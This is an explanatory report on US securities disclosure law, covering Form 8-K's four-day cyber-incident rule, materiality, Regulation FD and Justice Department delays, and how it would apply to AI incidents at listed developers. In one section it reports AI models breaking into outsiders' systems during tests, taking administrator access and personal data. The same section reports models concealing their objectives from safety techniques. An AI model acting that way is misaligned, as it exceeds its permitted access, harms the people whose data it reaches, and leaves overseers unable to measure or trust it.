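# Securities disclosure rules and the forced public revelation of AI incidents by listed companies

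## What must a listed company tell investors, and which AI developers are listed?

Securities disclosure rules are the laws, agency regulations and stock exchange requirements that oblige listed companies to tell investors about their business. A listed company is one whose shares trade on a public stock exchange. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency that Congress created in 1934, writes and enforces most of these rules. The SEC exists to protect investors and is not specifically responsible for the safety of companies' products. However, several developers of the most capable AI models are now listed companies, and a bad enough failure of one of their models would matter to investors. The company might then have to disclose the failure to everyone at the same time, while governments were still working out what had happened.

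### Scheduled reports and event reports

A listed US company publishes much of its information in scheduled reports. It files an annual report on Form 10-K and a shorter report on Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of its financial year. These contain financial statements, management's account of trends that could change the results, and "risk factors", which describe what could go wrong for the business. The largest companies have 60 days after the year ends to file the 10-K and 40 days after a quarter ends to file the 10-Q. If a company discovers a problem the day after it files its autumn 10-Q, its next scheduled report may be more than three months away.

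A listed company must file a Form 8-K when certain events occur, usually within four business days. The SEC's list of these events, each with its own item number, includes bankruptcy, a change of auditor, the departure of a chief executive and the signing of a major contract outside the ordinary course of business. Since December 2023 it has also included material cybersecurity incidents, under Item 1.05. No item mentions AI specifically. If important news fits no other item, the company may, but need not, report it under Item 8.01, "Other Events".

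### When news is material

Most of these duties apply only to material information. The Supreme Court defined the term in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what shareholders should have been told before voting on a takeover. A fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to treat it as important when choosing how to vote, or in other words, to see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of information available. The lower court had required only that a shareholder *might* consider the fact important. The justices thought this standard too low because managers afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivia.

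*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) applied the same definition to decisions to buy and sell shares, and dealt with events that may never happen. Basic, an industrial company, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was. The merger went ahead, and shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing its probability and its magnitude in light of all the company's activity. So a remote possibility can be material if the stakes are large enough. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion learns of a flaw that has a one-in-fifty chance of wiping out half its value. The expected loss is 0.02 × $750 billion, or $15 billion, which many investors would want to know about.

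The justices set no numerical threshold. The SEC's staff, writing about accounting errors in 1999, also warned companies against treating any single percentage as a safe threshold. Both the probability and the damage are hard to estimate for an AI incident. A company that has just caught a model doing something nobody intended may have only a rough guess at either, and that guess may change from hour to hour. The size of the company matters too. A failure in a product that brings in 2% of a conglomerate's revenue may not concern its investors, while the same failure could be material immediately at a company that sells only AI.

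### Silence, half-truths and the exchanges

US law places no general duty on listed companies to publish material news. An American company may stay silent unless something specific, such as an item on one of the SEC's forms, obliges it to speak. In the European Union and Hong Kong, by contrast, a listed company must, with some exceptions, publish "inside information" as soon as it practicably can. This means precise, non-public information likely to move its share price.

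Another source of duty is Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. It forbids false statements of material fact and half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they leave out a material fact. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a pure omission, where a company says nothing on a subject, does not violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements. Justice Sotomayor gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. If he tells his parents he had some dessert, that is a half-truth, but if he says nothing, it is a pure omission. In the case itself, a Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy, high-sulfur fuel oil, and an international shipping rule was about to shrink the market for it. Macquarie did not discuss the shipping rule in its filings. When it later announced that customers were giving up storage space,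 its shares fell by about 41%, and an investor sued over the earlier silence. The SEC can still act against a company that leaves required information out of a form, but private investors have a harder time doing so.

Companies can easily tell half-truths in their risk factors. In 2018 Google discovered a software bug that had exposed the personal data of users of its social network, Google+. Its parent, Alphabet, then filed two quarterly reports stating that its risk factors had not materially changed, and those risk factors described security failures as things that could happen. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that investors could sue over this, because a warning about a possible event may mislead when the event has already occurred. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. An AI developer that has written at length about what its models might do is in a similar position once a model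 does one of those things.

A company or executive with material news that is not yet public must also either disclose it or refrain from trading the company's shares. This makes long silences awkward for a company that is buying back stock, though it does not by itself force disclosure.

Stock exchange rules, read literally, impose a general duty to disclose material information, which federal law does not. Nasdaq requires its listed companies, except in unusual circumstances, to promptly disclose any material information that would reasonably be expected to affect the value of their securities. The New York Stock Exchange has a similar rule. In practice, Nasdaq lets a company delay disclosure if it can keep the matter confidential and immediate publicity would harm its legitimate aims, though the company may lose that permission if there are rumors or unusual trading. An exchange can halt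 trading in a company's shares or delist it, but courts have mostly refused to let investors sue over a breach of exchange rules. Because the duty is broad and the penalty is uncertain, it is hard to predict how quickly a company would disclose.

### Private conversations and Regulation FD

The SEC adopted Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") in 2000 to curb selective leaks. Companies used to brief favored analysts before everyone else, and the analysts' clients traded on the news. The regulation requires a company that deliberately gives material non-public information to certain people to give it to the public at the same time. If an executive reveals such information by accident, the company must publish it within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading, whichever is later.

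Regulation FD covers disclosures to brokers, investment advisers, fund managers and similar professionals, and to shareholders who could be expected to trade on what they hear. It exempts people who owe the company a duty of confidence, such as its lawyers, and people who expressly agree to keep the information secret. Government bodies are not among the recipients it covers, so a chief executive who telephones a security agency about a dangerous model is generally outside the regulation, and the call does not by itself oblige the company to tell anyone else. The position is less clear where the government is a shareholder that might trade, as the United States became when it bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. The STOCK Act of 2012 forbids federal employees, including officials who take such a call, to use non-public information from their work for private profit.

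### Which AI developers the rules bind

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have been publicly traded for years, and all four build large AI models alongside much bigger businesses. SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026), went public in 2026. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) puts SpaceX's first day of trading in the second week of June.

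Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the most recent of these companies to list. It confidentially filed a draft registration statement with the SEC at the start of June and published the statement, which a company must file before it first sells stock to the public, on October 26. The SEC declared the registration effective on November 18, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT. The offering price was $83 a share, and Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds of the public offering at about $93.5 billion. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, gave a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Since trading began, Form 8-K, Regulation FD and Nasdaq's prompt-disclosure rule have all applied to a company whose whole business is frontier AI, which is far from true of the four older companies.

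OpenAI is still private. It has also filed a confidential draft, which Dina reported on June 9, but a draft under review creates no duty to file public reports. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. A listing before 2027 looked unlikely by November, when Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, reported that its president, Greg Brockman, expected it to be *ready* for an offering that year. Until it lists, OpenAI does not have to file Form 8-K or follow an exchange's disclosure rules. Rule 10b-5 does apply to it, because the rule also covers sales of private companies' securities. Microsoft, which is listed, holds a large stake in OpenAI, so a disaster at OpenAI could become material news for Microsoft even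 if Microsoft did not cause it.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's registration statement (Form S-1) is the fullest account any AI developer has given investors of how its own technology could fail. According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), the risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX.

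Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that four of Anthropic's models entered outsiders' real systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. One of them found a password and used it to obtain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic told investors that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Anthropic was a private company until November, so Form 8-K did not apply to it, and it could choose when to publish the document containing this account. A similar incident in 2027 would raise the question of whether it had triggered Form 8-K's four-business-day deadline or Nasdaq's requirement to disclose "promptly".

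Anthropic was also frank about its safeguards, describing them as incomplete and writing that they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). A careful lawyer would choose that wording after the Google+ case because it acknowledges that circumvention has already happened. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights the more troubling admission that the models have become better at concealing their objectives from some safety techniques, so Anthropic's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". This could limit what Anthropic discloses, since a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

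A risk's inclusion in Anthropic's filing is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks it is. Ervine (2026) wrote in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?*, a securities-law blog post published months before the filing, that risk factors exist to describe what makes an investment speculative and to protect the company against lawsuits. Both purposes encourage companies to list many risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that it played down the danger "quite a lot". Chakravorti's objection is really to the materiality test, which measures importance to a reasonable investor. Under that test, harm to other people counts only so far as it affects the company through lawsuits,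 regulation or lost customers.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does not change the test for materiality. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated public purpose. Its directors may therefore weigh the public interest when deciding what to do about a dangerous model, but they must judge whether the news is material from an investor's point of view.

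A registration statement comes closer to requiring the whole truth than later reports do, but *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) overstates this when it says a developer is legally bound to tell the whole truth in such a filing. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement omits a material fact that the SEC's rules required, even if nothing in it is misleading. Macquarie's investors could not sue under Rule 10b-5 for that kind of omission.

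Lansing also quotes two passages that bear on what Anthropic might do in a crisis. In one, the company warns that any safety incident, "whether actual or perceived", could significantly damage its business. In the other, it complains that regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny or stricter requirements "compared to less transparent competitors". The quoted passage includes no examples or names of regulators, and a list of risk factors is a natural place for such a complaint. Still, the company is telling investors, under threat of liability, that its openness has put it at a disadvantage.

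Companies can report bad news about an AI system to governments differently from how they report it to investors. Rivals, foreign states and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw can read a Form 8-K within minutes of its filing. A government can instead receive a confidential government notification, a report that the authority does not publish when the company makes it; California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Regulation FD does not prevent a company from notifying officials before it tells the market, but it does not require this either, and the deadlines for telling investors may arrive before the officials have agreed on anything.

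This matters most in an AI emergency, an incident so serious and fast-moving that governments would want to act together before it became widely known. Would investors or governments learn of it first? And would a company that expected publicity to follow withhold an early private warning that could give governments time to act?

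## How does the SEC's four-day rule on cyber incidents work, and what has it produced?

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K is the closest thing in US securities law to a deadline for reporting a technical failure. The SEC adopted it on July 26, 2023. Most listed companies had to comply from December 18 of that year, and smaller ones from June 15, 2024. Its usual nickname, the four-day rule, is a little misleading because the four business days begin only when a company decides that an incident is material, which may take weeks.

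### What counts as a cybersecurity incident

In the release adopting the rule, the SEC (2023) defines a cybersecurity incident as "an unauthorized occurrence", or a series of related ones, on or conducted through a company's information systems. The occurrence must jeopardize the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or of the information in them. For example, someone may have read or altered data without permission, or a system may have stopped working.

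An unauthorized occurrence doesn't have to be an attack. If a company accidentally exposes its customers' records to outsiders, the SEC treats that as an incident. The harm also need not have happened yet. A company whose trade secrets have just leaked may have lost no sales, but it can foresee losing some once competitors have the secrets.

The definition also covers systems that a company uses but does not own, such as rented cloud servers. Many companies asked the SEC to exclude these systems because companies have little control over them. The SEC refused because an exclusion would let a company escape the rule by hiring contractors to run all its computers. After a breach at a cloud provider, the provider and each of its customers judge materiality separately, so some may have to file while others do not. A customer can generally rely on what the provider tells it through their normal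 channels, without investigating further.

The SEC first proposed that companies report minor incidents once they became material together. Companies objected that they had too many to track, and the SEC instead included "related" occurrences in its definition of an incident. Its examples are one attacker who strikes the same company repeatedly and several attackers who exploit the same flaw. It did not define "related" further.

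A company has to file only if the incident is material under the test the Supreme Court set out in *TSC Industries* and *Basic*. Some commenters wanted a numerical trigger, such as a percentage of revenue, but the SEC declined because some serious harms are hard to quantify. Damage to reputation or customer relations can make an incident material, and so can the prospect of lawsuits or government investigations. Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, gave a practical reason for the materiality test in a December 2023 statement, noting that some companies face attacks every day (Gerding (2023), in *Cybersecurity Disclosure*).

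### From discovery to filing

Once a company discovers an incident, it must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether the incident is material. The SEC had proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable" but softened the wording when companies complained that it would push them to judge before they had the facts. The rule sets no maximum number of days for this decision. It also lets the company choose who decides, such as the board, a committee or one or more executives.

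The SEC gave examples of delay it would consider unreasonable. A board committee may not put off its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to gather its members. A company may not change its internal procedures during an incident to gain more time to assess it. It also may not wait for complete information if it already knows enough to judge whether the incident is material. When intruders have reached a company's most valuable systems or copied large amounts of important data, the company may be able to tell that the incident is material long before it knows the full extent of the damage.

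A company has four business days to file after it determines that an incident is material. Suppose it discovers an intrusion on Monday, March 1, 2027, and its executives judge it material on Friday, March 12. The count starts the next Monday, so the filing is due on Thursday, March 18. A decision on Saturday would have the same deadline, because the count would still start on Monday. If the company files on the deadline, the public learns of the intrusion 17 days after the company did, and the company took 11 of those days to decide that it was material. If the executives had judged it material on the day they discovered it, the filing would have been due on Friday, March 5.

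How soon the public learns of an incident therefore depends mostly on how long a company can reasonably investigate. Even a company acting in good faith has some discretion over this, and the SEC would find it hard to prove from outside that executives had concluded the incident was material earlier than they admitted.

A few companies follow a different timetable. The Attorney General can postpone a filing for national security or public safety reasons. Telecommunications carriers that must first report a breach of customer data to the Secret Service and the FBI can wait up to seven business days after doing so to file. Foreign companies that report under the SEC's rules for foreign issuers use Form 6-K instead, and have to report a material cyber incident only if they disclose or publicize it abroad, to a stock exchange, or to their shareholders.

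### What the company has to describe

The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing. It must also describe the incident's actual or reasonably likely material impact on the company, including on its finances. The SEC originally also wanted companies to disclose whether the incident was still going on, whether anyone had stolen or altered data, and whether the company had fixed the problem. It dropped these as separate requirements after companies warned that the details would help attackers. A company may still have to mention stolen data if the theft makes the incident material.

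Companies may also leave out technical details about their systems, vulnerabilities and planned response if disclosing them would interfere with that response. They cannot use this exception to hide the incident itself. For example, a company can say that an intruder reached its customer database without explaining how.

If the company does not yet know something the form requires, it must say so in the filing and supply the information later in an amendment. In the example above, the company might report on March 18 that it cannot yet estimate its losses. If it works them out on Monday, April 5, the amendment is due by Friday, April 9. The company does not have to amend its filing for every new discovery, but it may have to correct a statement that turns out to have been false when made.

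Missing the deadline has limited legal consequences. Failing to file an Item 1.05 report does not by itself violate Rule 10b-5, and the company can still use a short registration form when it next sells securities. The SEC granted these protections because the rule makes managers judge materiality quickly. The protections do not cover false or misleading statements in the report. The SEC can still take action over a late filing, but Gerding assured companies that his staff would not "penalize foot faults", particularly in the rule's first year.

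### Why the SEC wanted the rule

Before the four-day rule, SEC staff in 2011 and the commissioners in 2018 issued guidance on how existing disclosure duties applied to cyber incidents. The agency decided that this had not worked well enough. Its staff found that of the 71,505 Forms 8-K that companies filed in 2022, only 35 reported material cyber incidents. Other companies disclosed incidents in an annual report, on a website or in a press release, and some did not say whether the incident was material.

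Disclosure was also slow. The SEC cited figures from the research firm Audit Analytics for breaches disclosed in 2021. Companies took an average of 42 days to discover a breach and then another 80 days to disclose it, though the median time from discovery to disclosure was 56 days. The figures do not include when each company realized that its breach was material, so they cannot be used to count how many disclosures would have broken the new rule.

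During such a gap, investors buy shares at a price that does not reflect the breach, while employees, suppliers and the attackers themselves may know about it. The SEC cited research by the law professors Joshua Mitts and Eric Talley on trading around breaches. A hacker who bets against a company's shares before the breach becomes public can profit when the price falls, so a long silence gives criminals another reason to attack. Managers also have a reason to keep quiet if they expect the news to hurt the share price. When disclosure is compulsory, investors can more reliably infer from a company's silence that it has probably not identified a material incident. The SEC thought that this might make it cheaper for companies to raise money, though it could not quantify the benefit.

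Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, compared a cyber incident to a factory fire, according to the law firm Cooley (2023). He argued that losing millions of files may matter to investors for the same reason that losing a factory does. The comparison works for the financial damage but is weaker on timing, because publicity can change what a hacker does next but doesn't make a fire spread.

Many of the more than 150 comment letters to the SEC made this objection. Companies feared that a public filing would alert the intruder while they were still trying to remove him, and would draw other attackers to the same weakness, especially if many firms relied on the same supplier. Some asked to wait until they had contained the incident. Others suggested a 30-day deadline or disclosure in the next quarterly report.

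The SEC responded by cutting the technical detail and adding the national-security delay, but it refused to let companies wait for containment. It acknowledged that news of an incident might still tip off attackers, but concluded that investors' need for timely information justified the risk. A company must therefore disclose a material incident even if it is still going on, unless the government intervenes. The SEC had ordinary cyberattacks in mind, and its release contains no similar analysis of failures that could mostly harm people other than the company's investors.

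### The two dissents

The commissioners approved the rule by three votes to two. Gensler, Caroline Crenshaw and Jaime Lizárraga voted for it and Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda voted against, according to *SEC Open Meeting July 26th, 2023* (2023), notes on the meeting by the securities-industry association SIFMA. SIFMA and other banking and securities groups have since asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05.

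Peirce argued that existing law already required companies to disclose material cyber incidents and that the SEC could punish those that did not. Her larger concern was that the filings would help criminals. An attacker could learn from a Form 8-K when the company had detected the attack, how much it knew and how badly it had been hurt, and could set the ransom accordingly (Peirce (2023), in *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers*). Amendments to the filing would then give the attacker newer information. The exception for technical detail only partly addresses this concern, because the company must still disclose the likely financial impact.

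In November 2023, a month before companies had to comply with the SEC's rule, the ransomware gang ALPHV reported one of its own victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the gang's attack within four days. The complaint had no legal basis at the time, but it showed that extortionists could use a disclosure rule as an additional threat against their victims.

Peirce also predicted that the short deadline would produce vague reports, that investors might overreact to them, and that nervous companies would report incidents that were not material. She thought the SEC had underestimated the cost, too, and cited one commenter's estimate of up to $308 million a year, compared with the SEC's figure of $16 million a year in professional fees for all affected companies. The two figures are not directly comparable because the higher one was for the broader proposal.

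Uyeda asked why cybersecurity deserved more disclosure than competition, taxes or supply chains, which he thought probably mattered more to most companies' share prices. He noted that a company reporting a cyber incident has to forecast the incident's effect in a Form 8-K, while a company making even a large acquisition does not have to forecast the acquisition's effect there (Uyeda, 2023, *Statement on the Final Rule*).

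Uyeda also argued that early disclosure could cause panic. Most investors hold shares in many companies, and an early report from one can make them doubt every other company that uses the same technology provider. He compared this to the regional bank failures of 2023, when speculation unsettled a whole sector. He doubted that a reasonable investor would insist on information that endangered national security or public safety, and he found it "perplexing" that the rule capped the delay for such cases at 120 days. The SEC's release allows further delay after that, but only if the SEC itself grants an exemption. The fear of contagion is most plausible where thousands of businesses depend on a single supplier, as they do with the largest cloud services and AI models.

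### The first filings

V.F. Corporation, which owns Vans and The North Face, reported a cyberattack on December 18, 2023, the first day the rule applied. It had detected the intruders five days earlier and said the attack was having a material impact on its operations, including its ability to fulfill orders. A month later it amended the filing to add that the attackers had probably taken the personal data of about 35.5 million customers. By then it no longer expected a material effect on its finances.

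On January 19, 2024, Microsoft reported that hackers linked to a foreign state had been reading the email of some of its senior leaders, which it had discovered a week earlier. The filing was puzzling because Microsoft used Item 1.05, the item for material incidents, but said the incident had not had a material impact on its operations. It had not yet decided whether a material financial effect was likely. Five days later, Hewlett Packard Enterprise filed a similar report about an intrusion it attributed to the same group. It had learned of that intrusion on December 12, 43 days before filing.

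Such wording can be consistent, since a company can judge an incident material because of what the intruders reached, before it knows what the damage will cost. But the law firm Jenner & Block thought that some companies were using Item 1.05 out of caution, without having found the incident material. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, called this practice unexpected, though Peirce had predicted it, and noted that it had increased the total number of cyber incident reports.

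Her prediction that investors would overreact to early reports fits less well with the most damaging case of the rule's first months. On February 22, 2024, UnitedHealth Group reported an attack, discovered the day before, on Change Healthcare, a subsidiary that processes medical payments across the United States. The company blamed a suspected state-backed group and had not determined that a material financial effect was likely. The attackers were ALPHV, the criminal gang that had reported MeridianLink, and the attack cost UnitedHealth about $3 billion in 2024. The early report was wrong about the culprit, as critics of fast disclosure might have expected, but it gave investors too little cause for alarm.

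### The shift to Item 8.01

In *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, published on May 21, 2024, Gerding (2024) tried to clear up the confusion. He recommended that companies use a different item, such as Item 8.01, to report incidents that were not material or that they had not yet assessed. Otherwise, investors might mistake minor incidents for serious ones or stop paying attention to Item 1.05. He stressed that he did not want to discourage voluntary reports. His statement had no legal force, and the text of Item 1.05 still does not forbid voluntary filings.

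A company that files under Item 8.01 must still decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material. If it decides the incident is material, it must file again under Item 1.05 within four business days of that decision. Gerding added that some incidents are so significant that a company should call them material before it can estimate their impact. The company should then file under Item 1.05, state that it does not yet know the impact, and amend the filing later.

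Companies now use both routes. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide by the data vendor sec-api.io, describes several filings from 2026. Stryker, which makes medical devices, reported an incident under Item 8.01 on March 11 and said it had not yet determined whether a material impact was likely. It published an update on the disruption to its operations the next day but, according to the guide, never filed under Item 1.05. Upbound Group also used Item 8.01, described its incidents as not material on the facts it had, and said it would reconsider if those facts changed.

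The biotechnology company Amgen, by contrast, filed under Item 1.05 in July, after intruders reached patients' health information and the company's proprietary data. River Financial, a bank holding company, filed under Item 1.05 on June 25 and amended the report three times over the next five weeks. The vendor picked these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how often companies use each route. But a search for Item 1.05 filings alone would miss some incidents that companies have made public, including one that disrupted a large manufacturer.

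The total number of filings is less certain. One count of unclear origin lists 161 incident filings, including amendments, from 117 companies by October 21, 2026. Even if the count is only roughly right, such filings are rare. The 117 companies that filed over almost three years are 1.6% of the roughly 7,300 that the SEC estimated were filing on its domestic forms when it adopted the rule. The count averages about 57 filings a year, up from the 35 that the SEC's staff found for 2022, but amendments may account for much of the increase.

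Four filings from the rule's first ten weeks suggest a faster pace than the 80-day average for 2021. V.F., Microsoft and UnitedHealth filed within a week of discovery, while Hewlett Packard Enterprise took six weeks. The sample is small and the companies are prominent, so these cases cannot establish what is typical. Only V.F. said in its first filing that the incident was having a material impact.

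### What happens to the share price

The SEC relied on share-price figures from before the rule. A 2021 study by Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues found that a company's shares fell by an average of 0.84%, relative to similar shares, in the three days after it announced a cyberattack. For the average company in the study, worth $58.9 billion, a drop of 0.84% would be about $495 million.

A biotechnology trade association objected that many shares move by that much on an ordinary day. The SEC replied that the study had already removed the ordinary movements of comparable shares, so what remained could be attributed to the attack. Both points are fair, since the effect is real on average but small enough that most shareholders would hardly notice it.

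The type of incident seems to matter more. A 2003 study by Katherine Campbell and colleagues, which the SEC also cited, found a clear fall in share prices when intruders reached confidential data and no significant reaction when they did not. Delay may matter too. Preeti Choudhary, an accounting professor, told the SEC that markets had responded badly to late disclosures. If so, a company that hides a breach to protect its share price may make the eventual fall worse.

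All of these findings share a weakness: before the rule, companies had more freedom to decide which attacks to announce, and some may have kept the most embarrassing ones quiet. The average fall after a compulsory disclosure could therefore be larger than 0.84%. But companies now also report incidents they consider minor, which would make the average smaller.

One prominent filing since then shows how hard the effect is to isolate. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase reported under Item 1.05 that criminals had bribed support staff for customer data, and that it expected the breach to cost it between $180 million and $400 million. Its shares fell about 7% that day. But news also broke that the SEC was investigating whether Coinbase had overstated its number of users, so the breach may explain only part of the fall.

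## When can the US government delay a disclosure?

The US government can postpone an Item 1.05 filing mainly through the Attorney General, who heads the Department of Justice. Under paragraph (c) of the item, the Attorney General must determine in writing that the disclosure "poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety" and notify the SEC, which does not assess the danger itself. The company may then delay the filing for as long as the Attorney General specifies, within fixed limits.

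The first delay can last up to 30 days from the date the filing would have been due. If the Attorney General finds that disclosure would still be dangerous, a second delay can add up to 30 days. A final delay of up to 60 days is available only in "extraordinary circumstances" and only for national security risks. The total limit is 60 days for public safety risks and 120 for national security risks, according to the ABA Banking Journal. After that, the Attorney General can only tell the SEC that more time is necessary, and the SEC decides whether to issue an exemptive order, which would release the company from the requirement.

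The company in the earlier example discovered an intrusion on March 1, 2027, and had to file by March 18. Its first delay could run until April 17, its second until May 17 and its third until July 16, which is 137 days after the discovery. If the danger were only to public safety, the last possible date would be May 17. A model failure that endangered hospital patients would clearly concern public safety, but delaying disclosure through June would require a separate case that the failure threatened national security.

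### How the exception entered the rule

The SEC's original proposal in March 2022 included no such delay. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Proposes to Expand Public Companies’ Cybersecurity Disclosure Obligations* (2022), a law firm's summary, noted that the proposal would not have let a company wait even for an investigation to finish. State laws on data breaches, by contrast, let companies postpone notices that would impede a criminal investigation. The SEC thought at the time that investors' need for timely disclosure justified "not providing for a reporting delay", but it asked the public whether the Attorney General should be able to postpone a filing for national security reasons.

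The SEC added the delay in response to comments, according to Gerding. The final version also covers public safety. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law noted that the SEC's rule was the only cyber reporting rule under which reports soon became public, which helps explain why companies cared so much about a delay.

Peirce still thought the exception too narrow. She wrote in her dissent that getting the Attorney General's approval within four days would be "quite a feat", and cited the Society for Corporate Governance, which had called it impossible. She also objected that so few officials could grant a delay. Under federal health-privacy law, a written request from any law enforcement official is enough to postpone notices to patients. Banking groups had wanted similar powers for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the country's civilian cyber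 defense, but under the final rule CISA has to persuade the Justice Department to grant a delay.

### What the Justice Department looks for

The Department of Justice (2023) published guidelines on these decisions on December 12, 2023, six days before most companies had to comply with the rule. The guidelines allow other authorized officials in the department to decide on the Attorney General's behalf.

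The department mainly asks whether *publishing* the incident would be dangerous. An attack on a power company may endanger many people, but a short notice to investors may not add to the danger. The department wrote that disclosures pose such threats "less often" than the incidents themselves, and that prompt disclosure often benefits national security. It also expects that most companies can describe an incident generally enough to be safe.

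The Justice Department expects a company to have grounds to request a delay in only a few situations. A company may have grounds if the attackers probably used a technique with no well-known remedy, such as exploiting a software flaw that has no patch, and news of the attack could lead to more attacks. It may also have grounds if the incident mainly affects a system containing information the government considers sensitive, including the company's research under government contracts, and disclosure would leave the system or the information open to further attack. Another situation is when a company is repairing critical infrastructure or another critical system, and revealing that it knows about the intrusion would undermine the repairs because the intruder might do more damage or find a better hiding place.

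Government agencies may know of other dangers that the company does not. Disclosure might expose a confidential source, especially if the company learned of the intrusion only because an agency warned it. It might also spoil an operation to arrest the attackers or seize their servers, or interfere with critical system repairs that the government is carrying out or knows about.

An agency can start the process in these situations, but the guidelines call for the company's agreement. Item 1.05(c) provides that a company "may" delay, so the Attorney General's finding permits a delay but does not require one. A company that would rather publish, perhaps because it expects a leak, can still do so under this rule.

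Eun Young Choi, then a senior Justice Department official, said that when deciding whether to allow a delay, the department would probably worry more about disclosing an attack that involved "a zero-day and a nation-state" than a "run-of-the-mill phishing attack", according to The Record's *FBI explains how companies can delay SEC cyber incident disclosures*. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has had time to fix it.

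### How a company asks

A company that wants a delay contacts the FBI, either directly or through another agency such as CISA or the Secret Service. The FBI's policy is to process a request within two hours, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023). In that time, its staff confirm that the company is publicly traded and has had a cyber incident, check the FBI's records, and refer the request to the Justice Department with an evaluation of whether disclosure would be dangerous. The Justice Department can use the rest of the four business days to decide.

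The company must make its request immediately after judging the incident material, and the FBI does not process late requests. The company must describe the incident, what it affected, any suspected culprits and the state of repairs. The Record reported that the FBI also denies any request without the exact date, time and time zone of the company's decision. A request therefore creates a written record of when the four-day deadline started running, which outsiders would otherwise find hard to establish.

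Because four business days is short, the Department of Justice advises companies to call the FBI "well before" they have finished deciding whether an incident is material. Some companies worried that calling would imply that the incident was material, but Gerding quoted a staff answer stating that it does not. He added that a company may alert the government as soon as it discovers an incident, provided this does not unreasonably delay its decision about materiality.

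The SEC's staff explained the timing of delays in three other answers, 104B.01 to 104B.03, which Jenkins (2023) reprinted in *Cybersecurity*, a post on a blog for corporate lawyers. A company that asks for a delay must still file by the original deadline if the Attorney General refuses or does not reply. If the company already has one delay and fails to get another, it must file within four business days after the current delay expires. In the example above, the first delay ends on Saturday, April 17, so the filing would be due on Thursday, April 22. The Attorney General can also end a delay early if the danger has passed, and the company then has four business days from the notice to file.

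Under these answers, the company bears the consequences if the government responds slowly. Davis Wright Tremaine advised companies to prepare the Form 8-K while they wait for a reply. A company that wants a second delay should ask at least five business days before the first one ends.

The Attorney General may also grant a partial delay. For example, the company might have to report when an incident happened but could withhold its nature or scope. This protects the sensitive details but still tells investors, journalists and the attackers that something serious has happened.

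The guidelines have no legal force, so a company cannot use them to insist on a delay. The department alone decides whether there is a substantial risk and how long it lasts. One sentence in the guidelines would allow the final 60-day period for public safety as well as national security, but that conflicts with the text of the rule, which the guidelines quote correctly elsewhere.

### The known delays

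At least two companies have used the exception. AT&T was the first known to do so, after hackers copied its customers' call and text records from a cloud platform. The records covered nearly all of its wireless customers, mostly for a six-month period in 2022. They did not include customers' names or the content of calls or messages, though public tools can often match a phone number to a name.

According to AT&T's *Form 8-K* (2024), the company learned on April 19, 2024, that hackers claimed to have stolen files, and the hackers kept copying files until April 25. On May 9 and again on June 5, the Justice Department found that a delay in disclosure was warranted. AT&T filed on July 12, 84 days after it heard of the theft.

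The filing lists May 6 as the date of the event it reports, which was probably the day AT&T judged the incident material. If so, the filing was originally due on May 10, and the department made its first finding the day before. Two full delays would have lasted until July 9, and AT&T would then have had four more business days to file, until July 15.

The case shows that the department can act within the time the SEC allows, which Peirce had doubted. But the FBI said at the time that AT&T had contacted it before deciding whether the incident was material, which left more time to consider a delay. AT&T also reported that it was helping law enforcement to arrest those involved, and that it understood police had apprehended at least one person. The company did not give the department's reasons for the delays, though the effort to make arrests would fit the category for planned arrests and seizures.

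F5, which makes equipment and software for managing network traffic, used the exception in 2025. According to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), the company learned on August 9 that hackers working for a foreign state had entered its systems. They had been there for a long time and had taken some of the source code of its BIG-IP products and information about flaws that F5 had not yet made public. The Justice Department approved a delay on September 12, and F5 filed on October 15.

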